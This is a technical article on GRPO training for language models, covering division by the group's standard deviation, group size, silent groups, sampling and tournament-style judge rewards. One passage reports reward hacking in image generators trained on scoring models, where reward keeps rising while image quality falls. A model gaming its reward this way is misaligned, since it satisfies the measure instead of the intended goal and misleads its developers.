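Many developers use GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Average reward and win rate then rank answers the same way, so group size can't change which answer is preferred. It instead changes how much improvement on one prompt counts relative to improvement on another.

Let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common training methods maximise the average of some increasing function h(p) over the prompts. Without the division, GRPO has h(p) = p. In a large group, the division turns the gradient of p into

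(gradient of p) / √(p(1−p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, published the same result that month.

The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to about 60%. Under h(p) = p, it would count only as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

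Real groups are finite, and Davis and Recht give the exact function for any G. Let s be the number of correct responses among the other G − 1 in the group. Being correct rather than wrong then raises a response's advantage by

w_s = √((G−s−1)/(s+1)) + √(s/(G−s)).

The slope of h at p is the average of w_s over the possible values of s, which follow a binomial distribution with success rate p. For G = 2, w_s is always 1, and for G = 3 it is always √2. A constant slope means that h is a straight line, so groups of two and three maximise the plain success rate even with the division. The curve starts to bend at G = 4:

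| Group size (G) | Value of a small gain at p = 5%, relative to the same gain at p = 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 1.69 |
| Very large | 2.29 |

These figures leave out the small constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation. A larger constant brings the target closer to the plain success rate.

The arcsine target therefore describes small groups on hard prompts poorly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how much of the large-group gradient a finite group delivers on average. A group of 8 responses delivers 93% for a prompt the model solves half the time but only 54% for one it solves 5% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 11 responses for the first prompt and 69 for the second.

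### Which targets a finite group can represent

A developer could replace GRPO's advantages with other numbers that depend on how many responses in the group are correct. Davis and Recht show that the slope of h is then a polynomial in p of degree at most G − 1, so h has degree at most G. The right advantages can produce any such polynomial.

One example is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. It equals 1 − (1−p)^k, which has degree k, so a developer can target it exactly, but only with a group of at least k responses (G ≥ 8 for pass@8).

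Neither the arcsine function nor the logarithm is a polynomial. The arcsine function's slope becomes infinite at p = 0, whereas GRPO's slope there is √(G−1). Averaging the gradients of only the correct responses in each group comes close to maximising log p. To target log p exactly, the developer has to keep sampling until a set number of responses are correct, so the group size can't be fixed.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to adapt existing GRPO code to maximise a chosen function F(p), where p is the probability of a correct response. They multiply each GRPO advantage by F′(p̂) × √(p̂(1−p̂)), where p̂ is the share of correct responses in the group. For F(p) = p, this cancels GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the method estimates p from the group, it is only approximate when the group size G is small.

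It is less clear which function a developer should want. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to p itself. Every increasing function has the same best solution if there is only one prompt, or if the model can solve every prompt. The choice of function matters when progress on some prompts comes at the expense of others, or when training stops early, as it usually does in practice.

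### Ordinal and cardinal targets

A target is ordinal if it depends only on which reward is higher, and cardinal if it also depends on the size of the difference. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its target is ordinal for G = 2 and becomes more cardinal as the group grows. Without that division, the target is cardinal at every group size. Which is better depends on what the rewards mean.

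If 10 in the safe-or-risky example is really ten times as valuable as 1, the risky answer is better and training on win rate favours the wrong one. But the 10 may come from a reward model, whose scale depends partly on how someone collected the comparisons, as the best-of-N results showed. Changing that scale without reordering the rewards can reverse which answer is better under a cardinal target, such as average reward, but not under an ordinal one, such as win rate. If the risky answer's payoff were 2 instead of 10, every ranking of individual rewards would stay the same, but its average would fall to 0.8 and the safe answer would be better on both measures.

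Noise in the rewards makes the otherwise ordinal target depend partly on the size of the gap between true scores. Suppose a judge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. With G = 2, the better response has an expected advantage of 0.52 if its true score is 1 point higher, 0.84 if it is 2 points higher and 0.995 if it is 4 points higher. The expected advantage therefore grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the gap is small, and levels off when it is large. However, every group without a tie produces advantages of +1 and −1, even when the two responses are equally good and the noise decides which one wins.

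Random rewards can also bring back cycles, even though each response receives a single number. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 2, 4 or 9, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. So there is no best answer under a win-rate target, and all three are equally good under an average-reward target.

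Heavy-tailed rewards, where a few scores are extremely high, cause a different problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits any one advantage to √(G−1), which is 1 for G = 2, 2.6 for G = 8 and 7.9 for G = 64. This limits the effect of a single extreme score, but the outlier also makes the other advantages in the group nearly identical. If one response in a group of eight scores 1,000 and the others score between 0 and 1, the other seven all get an advantage of about −0.38, whether they were good or bad. Without the division, the differences between those seven remain, but the outlier's advantage is about 875 and dominates the batch. Limiting extreme scores before computing advantages helps in both cases.

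### The case for dropping the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version of GRPO that does not divide by each group's standard deviation. They argue that this division creates a "question-level difficulty bias" because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

Bay and Yearick quantify this using 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for a Llama model. In the limit of large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with G = 8, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so most of the bias is absent at that size. "Bias" here means that the division narrows the difference in average update between prompts. A prompt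 solved 5% of the time still gets a smaller average update than one solved half the time.

Graded rewards give a stronger reason to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that with this division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the differences in the second group may only be noise from the judge. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training and validation rewards both rose faster and peaked higher without the division.

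Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel a developer's settings. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), a correct response earns between 1 − α and 1, with more for shorter ones, so α is meant to set how much brevity matters. But if every response in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly over that range, the shortest gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever α is. Even a tiny α would then create strong pressure to be brief. In the paper's experiment, the division made responses shorten rapidly, and accuracy fell too.

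### The case for keeping it

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to set the step size for each prompt. For right-or-wrong rewards, it proves that the objective curves less sharply on prompts where the rewards vary less. Training can safely take longer steps on those prompts, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens them. The paper's proof of faster convergence assumes that each prompt has one correct response and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others.

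This is compatible with the arcsine result, since the same division can both speed up training and change how much each prompt counts. If the model can eventually solve every prompt, only the speed matters. In Ge and colleagues' experiments on school and competition mathematics, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, but made no statistically significant difference for a 7-billion-parameter model.

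Other experiments with mathematics also find small effects. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing at all, and found no significant difference in performance or response length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by standard deviation and by response length, on a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO in one run, so its lead is about as large as the difference between repeated runs. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, comparing it with standard GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

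The theory predicts such small effects for right-or-wrong rewards, because both versions favour the same answers and the extra weight on extreme prompts is modest in groups of eight. The effects are weak evidence of what happens with learned or graded rewards, where the two versions can favour different answers.

In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training techniques on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They found that removing the standard deviation helped when most rewards in a group were nearly equal, as with easy problems. As a compromise, they recommend subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the size of updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes. It also divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so it doesn't favour extreme prompts, and in a large batch one group's rewards barely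 affect that number. The risky answer in the example would then stay ahead at every group size. The compromise still relies on the reward scale meaning the same thing for every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training on same-prompt pairs does not guarantee.

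## How group size affects noise, bias and cost in training

Group size also determines how noisy each GRPO update is and how many responses the developer has to generate. Most theory on this leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation, so the target is the average reward at every group size, and only the quality of the estimate changes.

### An average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that the update for one prompt is then an average over all pairs of responses in the group. Let s_i be the gradient of the log-probability of response i, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that response more likely. Then

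update = average over all pairs i, j of ½ (s_i − s_j)(reward_i − reward_j).

This formula uses a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each reward with the average of the other G − 1 rewards. Using GRPO's group mean instead only adds the factor 1 − 1/G described earlier.

The proof takes two steps. First, a response's reward minus the average of the others equals the average of its differences from each of them. With rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the first response is 0.4 above the average of the other three, and its differences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 also average 0.4. Second, each pair appears twice in the total, once for each response, and adding the two terms gives the formula. Every pair therefore pushes the model towards its better response and away from its worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward.

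Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic, and in 1948 Wassily Hoeffding worked out how its error behaves. Eight responses form 28 pairs in one group, but only four if the developer splits them into groups of two. The 28 pairs share responses, so, like the pairs from a ranking, they carry much less information than 28 independent comparisons.

If rewards are simply right or wrong, only pairs with one correct and one wrong response count. A group with k correct responses has k(G − k) of these pairs. Bay and Yearick show that, with the division included, the update is exactly

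σ × (average s of correct responses − average s of wrong responses), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the multiplier is σ². In a group of eight, four correct responses give multipliers of 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it, while one correct response gives 0.33 and 0.11. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gave an equivalent formula a few months earlier.

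### The best group size for a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford N responses per training step and divides them among B prompts, so that N = B × G. Larger groups then mean fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact mean squared error of the update:

error = c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

The first term comes from the choice of prompts. Different prompts push the model in different directions, and c₁ measures this variation. The second comes from the randomness of the responses and would remain even if the developer knew the model's true average reward on each prompt. The third is the extra error from estimating that average from only G − 1 other responses.

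With N fixed, the first term equals c₁G/N and grows with G, the second stays at c₂/N, and the third shrinks. The total is lowest at

G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

For example, if c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is 8. The next table shows the error for this case in units of c₁/N, assuming that c₂ equals c₃. This is roughly true when individual responses are very noisy and the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward.

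| Group size (G) | Choice of prompts | Randomness of responses | Estimated baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 49 | 49 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 49 | 16.3 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 49 | 7 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 49 | 3.3 | 68.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 49 | 0.8 | 113.8 |

Doubling or halving the best group size raises the error by less than 10% here, so a developer who guesses roughly right loses little.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much error comes from estimating the baseline. They had three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model answer 500 arithmetic questions and compared GRPO's update with one that used the true average reward. The errors of the two updates were already close with eight responses per question and nearly identical with 32 or 64. This fits the formula, in which the third term is 1/(G − 1) of the second when c₂ equals c₃, or 14% for G = 8 and 3% for G = 32.

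Zhou and colleagues also described the best group size as universal, because its formula does not include N or the number of training steps. But c₁ and c₃ depend on the model, which changes as it trains. Gong and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, measured the error at four points in training on four datasets and found that the best G varied between datasets and over time. At some of those points, the error was also very sensitive to G, unlike in the table.

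They therefore estimate the ratio c₃/c₁ during training, using a small pilot batch sampled at the start, after 25 steps, after 50, and every 50 steps from then on, and reset G each time. The ratio is hard to estimate when c₁ is close to zero. A simple estimate of c₁ includes noise from the responses, so it is too high and makes the chosen groups too small. Subtracting that noise can leave an estimate near zero, which makes the chosen groups enormous. To address this, they penalize each candidate group size according to how uncertain its estimated error is. In experiments on synthetic puzzles, mathematics and code, models trained this way did better than models trained with fixed group sizes, and training took modestly longer.

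### Silent groups

If every response in a group is right, or every response is wrong, there are no mixed pairs and the group is silent. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Bay and Yearick applied this to Big-Math, their set of mathematics problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. The last column of the table shows their results.

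| Group size (G) | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 10% of the time | All Big-Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 43% | 44% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 19% | 32% |
| 64 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 17% |

When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were silent, so the formula's assumption of independent attempts does little harm.

The last column falls slowly because Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none. Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as silent at any group size. That is probably too pessimistic for some of the unsolved problems, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

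The share of groups that give no training signal can exaggerate how much computation small groups waste. Suppose a developer generates 16 responses to problems that the model solves 10% of the time. One group of 16 gives no signal 19% of the time. A group of two gives no signal 82% of the time, but the chance that all eight groups of two give none is only 20%, so the developer is almost equally likely to get some signal either way.

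### Is the advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that silent groups distort what the model learns from the other groups. They leave out the division by the standard deviation and compare each advantage with the value it would have if the developer knew p exactly, which is 1 − p for a correct response and −p for a wrong one.

If a model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time (p = 0.1) and responses are sampled in groups of eight, about 43% of groups contain no correct response and give no training signal. The rest contain at least one, so their success rate is at least 12.5% and averages 17.6%. The success rate in every mixed group is therefore higher than the model's true rate on the prompt. In these groups, a correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79, and a wrong response gets −0.17. Measured against the true success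 rate, these would be 0.90 and −0.10.

These two gaps have different causes. The first comes from the factor 1 − 1/G, since 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79. A group that contains a correct response is silent only if the other seven are also correct, which almost never happens at p = 0.1, so leaving out silent groups barely changes this average. A leave-one-out baseline removes the factor and restores 0.90.

The second gap comes from looking only at mixed groups. When one response is wrong, the other seven are also wrong 48% of the time, and all eight get an advantage of zero. Including those groups makes the average advantage of a wrong response 0.52 × (−0.168) = −0.0875, which is exactly −0.10 × 7/8. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't remove this gap, and it raises the average penalty in mixed groups from −0.17 to −0.19.

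| Average advantage at p = 0.1, G = 8 | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate known | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Group mean, mixed groups only | 0.79 | −0.17 |
| Leave-one-out, mixed groups only | 0.90 | −0.19 |
| Group mean, all groups | 0.79 | −0.09 |
| Leave-one-out, all groups | 0.90 | −0.10 |

For easy prompts, the pattern reverses. Mixed groups make the model look worse than it is, and wrong responses get too small a penalty. Both effects shrink as groups grow.

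Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased when all groups are included, so their theorem is narrower than the title suggests. Standard GRPO keeps groups whose responses all receive the same reward. These groups contribute zero to the update, which exactly offsets the overly large penalties in the other groups. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the average update therefore still points in the right direction.

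They also propose a correction that multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on whether the group did better or worse than a running average of the model's success rate. If one of eight responses is correct and the running average is 50%, the correct response's advantage is multiplied by 1.45 and the wrong responses' penalties by 0.69. These figures leave out a constant that applies to every response. Adding the correction to standard GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, replacing the running average with a fixed threshold of 50% gave 47.8%.

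These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence that bias was the problem. The correction gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts, which changes the training objective and could improve results even if the original advantages were unbiased.

### Replacing silent groups

The conditional bias matters more if a developer replaces silent groups. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, does this through dynamic sampling, which generates extra groups and keeps only the mixed ones. The effect on training depends on where the replacements come from.

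Groups whose responses all get the same reward contribute nothing, so the average update from a mixed group equals the average over all groups divided by the chance that a group is mixed. At p = 0.1 and G = 8, that chance is 57%, so the average update from a mixed group is 1.76 times the average over all groups. At p = 0.5 and the same G, the ratio is only 1.01.

If the developer keeps drawing new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, hard and easy prompts gain influence, which changes the objective. If the developer moves on to another random prompt instead, hard and easy prompts enter the batch less often, which cancels the effect of their larger updates. For example, a prompt with p = 0.1 enters the batch in only 57% of its draws, but its update is 1.76 times as large when it does. The average direction of training stays the same, but the steps become longer.

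Bay and Yearick simulated the first kind of replacement with 6,000 prompts, using one adjustable number per prompt instead of a shared language model. The version that redrew silent groups improved fastest per step on the hardest quarter of prompts, but it generated 3.5 times as many responses. The share of silent groups also rose during training, because the model learned to solve more prompts on every attempt. Replacing these groups therefore requires more extra responses as the model improves.

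### Why experiments on group size disagree

Experiments that vary G have recommended anything from 2 to 128, largely because they hold different things constant.

Some studies keep the number of training steps the same and let larger groups use more responses. Larger groups are unlikely to do worse with this extra data, so the useful result is the size at which the gains stop. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tried group sizes (G) from 1 to 16 on an 8-billion-parameter search agent. Accuracy rose quickly at first and levelled off around G = 8. Unlike plain GRPO, its method ranks positions within responses as well as comparing whole responses. In *Search-E1* (2026), which also trains a search agent, cutting G from 5 to 3 lowered performance by 0.9 points, partly because groups of three often gave no training signal.

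*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared groups of 2, 4 and 8 on school mathematics and found that the training objective fluctuated less with larger groups. A stronger drift penalty also reduced the fluctuations, but too strong a penalty slowed learning. Smoother training does not necessarily produce a better final model, and the larger groups again used more responses per prompt.

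Zhou and colleagues instead fixed the number of responses at 1,024 per step and varied G from 4 to 128, so the number of prompts per step fell from 256 to 8. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics five times for each group size. From step 300 onwards, G = 32 always had the highest average accuracy, with lower accuracy at both extremes, as the error formula predicts. But most of the differences were not statistically significant.

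They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH dataset, once per setting, with three budgets:

| Responses per step | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

Accuracy is highest with a group size of 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest. But it jumps up and down between neighbouring sizes, and all six results in the last row lie within one percentage point of each other, so these runs aren't enough to reliably tell 16 from 64.

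Zhou and colleagues suspect that the apparent shift to 128 comes from the limited number of training problems, which their theory leaves out. Drawing each batch without repeats can't explain the shift alone, because the correction for it, given by Gong and colleagues, lowers the error by the same amount at every group size. Reusing the same problems over many steps might matter more.

A third approach is to compare runs at equal compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models solving mathematics problems. For the same number of distinct training samples, G = 32 gave the lowest test loss. For the same compute, small groups did best at low budgets and large groups at high ones. The error formula doesn't predict this for a fixed model, because the best G in the formula doesn't depend on the budget. One possible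 reason for the difference is that longer training leaves fewer problems that the model solves about half the time.

*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) applied GRPO to classical reinforcement learning environments instead of language models. Groups of 8 generally beat groups of 16 to 128. Larger groups meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience, which seems to have outweighed the benefit of a steadier baseline. These tasks are too different from language to suggest a particular group size for a language model, but the same trade-off applies whenever a larger group delays the next update.

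### Groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for small groups in *It Takes Two*. They point out that a group of two with one right and one wrong answer works much like a DPO pair, since training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one. They argue that GRPO works because of this contrast, and that a larger group only estimates it more precisely.

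The revised paper reports that G = 2 kept 98.1% of the performance of G = 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. This is a slightly more cautious claim than in the first version, which described the two as "on par". If G = 16 scored 50% on a test, G = 2 would score about 49%.

Since 12.5% is exactly 2/16, the two settings must have used the same number of groups. G = 16 therefore had eight times as many responses as G = 2 and gained about 2%. This doesn't show which size is better for a fixed number of responses, because the developer could have used the responses saved with G = 2 for more prompts or more steps.

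The loss is small even though the updates are much noisier. With the constants from the earlier table and the same number of prompts, the error of each update is about 12 times as large at G = 2 as at G = 16. But training takes many small steps, and much of the noise averages out over them. More precise updates therefore help less than the error of a single step suggests, which may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found such small differences.

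Groups of two have a clearer disadvantage on very hard prompts if the number of groups stays the same. When the success rate p is 0.01, only 2% of pairs contain both a success and a failure, compared with 15% of groups of 16. Group size can also affect more than precision, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the objective depend on the group size G. This effect is most serious when rewards are graded.

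### Giving some prompts more responses

A developer doesn't have to use the same G for every prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) contrasts a moderate problem, which the model solves on its second attempt, with a hard one that it solves on its tenth. Two to four responses are enough to get a mixed group for the first, while a group of eight would be silent for the second. On average, a model needs

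1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

attempts to produce both a right and a wrong answer. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1, and about 100 at p = 0.01.

This suggests giving hard prompts more responses, as do Bay and Yearick's calculations. They aim to bring each prompt's update close to its large-group value in relative terms, which requires a group size roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's solve rate. A prompt solved 10% of the time would then get 2.8 times as many responses as one solved half the time.

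Minimising the total error of the batch leads to the opposite advice. A response's reward varies most when p is near 0.5, so extra responses reduce noise most there. If the gradients of all responses are about the same size, the second term of the error formula is lowest when group sizes are proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt solved 10% of the time would get only 0.6 times as many responses as one solved half the time. The first rule suits a developer who wants the model to learn to solve hard problems, and the second suits one who wants the most accurate update for average success.

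The rule for when to stop sampling can also introduce bias. If the developer samples each group until it contains both a right and a wrong answer, the average success rate in these groups at p = 0.1 is 21%, about twice the true rate. This is the same conditional bias as before, but with no silent groups to offset it. The developer can avoid it by setting each group's size in advance, based on the model's earlier results on that prompt, and averaging the update within each prompt so that prompts with more responses don't automatically count more.

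### Learned preference rewards

Most of these experiments use answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, so they are only indirect evidence about training on learned preferences. Chang and colleagues' image experiments used preference rewards from an AI judge, but they kept G at 8.

The pairwise formula holds for any reward that depends only on the prompt and the response. It uses only reward differences within a group, so it also cancels the arbitrary zero point that a reward model can have for each prompt. Exact ties are rare when a reward model gives fine-grained scores, so few groups provide no training signal. But a developer may skip groups whose scores are too close together. Yang and colleagues prove that skipping them brings back the conditional bias whenever their average reward differs from that of the remaining groups.

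A noisy judge is a reason to use larger groups. Independent random errors in the scores increase c₂ and c₃ but leave c₁ unchanged, so the best G for a fixed number of responses goes up. Consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers, remain at any group size. If the judge compares every pair, the number of comparisons can limit G.

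## Tournaments inside a training group

GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group, and developers often get it from a judge that scores each response separately. Some developers now run a tournament within the group instead. The judge compares responses two at a time, and each response's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins or how far it advances. The tournament format determines which pairs the judge compares, so it affects the compute used in training, the noise in the rewards and sometimes the training target.

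### When scores bunch together

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to plan trips and write research reports using search tools. As a model improves at such tasks, its responses to one prompt become more alike, and a judge that scores them separately may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. When the researchers had a judge score the same responses to one example prompt several times, the scores for a single response varied about as much as the scores of different responses. The researchers call this problem discriminative collapse.

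GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which keeps the updates large even when little real information is left. If the responses' true quality and the judge's errors have equal standard deviations, errors account for half of the variance in the advantages. If the responses become so similar that the standard deviation of their quality is only a fifth of that of the errors, errors account for 96% of the variance, even though the advantages have the same overall spread as before.

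Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar problem in image generators and called it "illusory advantage". They blame it for reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality falls. When they trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on scores from HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and collapsed after about 160 steps. With another scoring model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

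But bunched scores are sometimes correct, because equally good responses should get equal scores. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges seldom declare a tie when they compare such responses directly. A tournament therefore helps only if direct comparison lets the judge detect real differences that it misses when scoring.

### Formats for a group of eight

In a round-robin, the judge compares all 28 pairs, and each response's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.

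Comparing every response with a single anchor takes much less computation. ArenaRL's anchor is the response the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, and the other seven responses are random samples. The seven comparisons form a star. Wins and losses against the anchor only sort the other seven into two groups, so ArenaRL's judge also scores both responses in each comparison. The anchor's seven scores are averaged, and the responses are then ranked by score.

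A knockout also takes seven comparisons but produces only four levels: the winner, the runner-up, two semi-final losers and four first-round losers. Even if the better response always wins, a random draw can rank the second-best response too low. It reaches the final only if it starts in the opposite half of the draw from the best response, which has a four-in-seven chance of happening. There is a one-in-seven chance that it meets the best response in the first round and gets the same rank as the worst.

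A seeded knockout uses an estimated ranking to keep the favourites apart. Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), in *Tournament design*, describe the standard bracket for eight. One half has 1 v 8 and 4 v 5, and the other has 2 v 7 and 3 v 6, so the top two can meet only in the final. ArenaRL takes its seeds from the seven anchor comparisons, which brings the total to 14 comparisons. Its bracket swaps the third and fourth seeds, so the top seed would meet the third in the semi-final. The judge's accumulated scores rank responses that are eliminated in the same round.

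Double elimination removes a response only after its second loss. With eight responses, the main bracket has seven contests, and its losers move to a second bracket with six more. The winners of the two brackets then meet, which makes 14 contests, or 15 if the unbeaten response loses and the rules require a rematch.

A Swiss tournament for eight responses has three rounds of four comparisons, or 12 in all. The first round pairs responses at random, and each later round pairs responses that have the same record so far. One response finishes with three wins, three finish with two, three finish with one, and one finishes with none. ArenaRL breaks ties by the Buchholz score, which is the total number of wins by a response's opponents.

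The table compares the formats. The last column shows how many of the 28 pairs would be in the right order if the judge never made a mistake and a coin toss broke ties. A random order would get 50%.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 responses | Comparisons for 16 responses | Pairs in the right order (8 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor of random quality, wins and losses only | 7 | 15 | 75% |
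| Random knockout | 7 | 15 | 79% |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 88% |
| Seeded knockout, correct seeds | 14 | 30 | 88% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 30–31 | 93% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 100% |

ArenaRL judges each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, which doubles the number of calls. Judges also make mistakes, and these do more harm in a knockout than in a round-robin. A single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response in the first round of a knockout, whereas a response's place in a round-robin depends on seven verdicts.

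### What research on sport adds

Devriesere and colleagues list 15 studies of ranking accuracy, and in 11 of them some form of single knockout was the worst format tested. They also describe a study of Czech ice hockey in which adding a knockout stage after a double round-robin cut the strongest team's chance of winning the title from 48% to 39%.

The best format depends on whether the organiser wants a winner or a full ranking. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments with 32 entrants under six sets of winning probabilities. Their knockout included extra matches among the losers to settle every place, so it had 80 matches, the same as five Swiss rounds. The Swiss format put fewer pairs in the wrong order in 56% of simulated tournaments when the probabilities were based on chess ratings, and in 94% when differences in skill were largest.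 The two formats were about equally good at finding the winner, so a knockout is reasonable for choosing the preferred response in a DPO pair. It suits GRPO less well, because GRPO uses the whole order and the knockouts used in training have no extra matches among the losers.

Repeating matches between the same opponents was an inefficient way to improve the knockout's ranking. When Sziklai and colleagues had each pair play three matches instead of one, the number of misordered pairs fell by less than 8%. Adding a second knockout, arranged so that early opponents could not meet early again, reduced the number further and required fewer matches. Repeating a comparison in the same order is even less useful with an AI judge set to give its most likely answer, because the judge will usually give the same verdict.

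The shape of the bracket also affects how often the best response wins. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves that if one entrant is better than the rest and the others are all equal, the better entrant has the highest chance of winning in a balanced bracket and the lowest when a running champion faces one new entrant at a time. For example, if the best of eight responses wins any comparison 80% of the time, it wins a balanced knockout 51% of the time, but only 42% of the time when a running champion faces new responses in random order.

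In simulations by Sziklai and colleagues, seeding improved accuracy by up to 10% when the organiser knew the true ranking, but by at most 3% when the seeds were as unreliable as chess ratings. In training, there are no past results to base seeds on, so ArenaRL must use half of its comparisons to find them, but these comparisons also provide evidence about the current responses.

Seeding also gives two equally good responses different opponents. If preferences are cyclic, it can make it impossible for a strong response to win. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) proves that an entrant outside the top two seeds may be unable to win under any permitted bracket, even if it can beat every rival but one. Suppose that response X loses only to the top seed, and that only the second seed can beat the top seed. The top two seeds cannot meet before the final, so the top seed always reaches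 it and X can never win. In an unseeded bracket, X could win if the second seed eliminated the top seed before X had to face it.

### ArenaRL

Zhang and colleagues tested five of these formats, leaving out the unseeded knockout. They used each format to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in groups of eight. For 250 travel requests, two AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from strong closed models. Before reinforcement learning, the model had won 16.4% of such comparisons.

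| Training format | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| One anchor | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 32.9% |

They conclude that the seeded knockout ranks responses almost as accurately as a round-robin with half the comparisons. The results support this only indirectly, because they measure the trained models rather than the order of the responses. With 250 requests, each win rate also has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish formats with similar win rates.

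Double elimination did worse than the seeded knockout, although it would rank responses better if the judge made no errors and ties were broken by coin toss. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse result to its random starting draw. The tie-breaks may also matter. In the seeded knockout, every response has already faced the same anchor, so the scores used to separate the four first-round losers are partly comparable. In double elimination, each score comes from a match against a different opponent.

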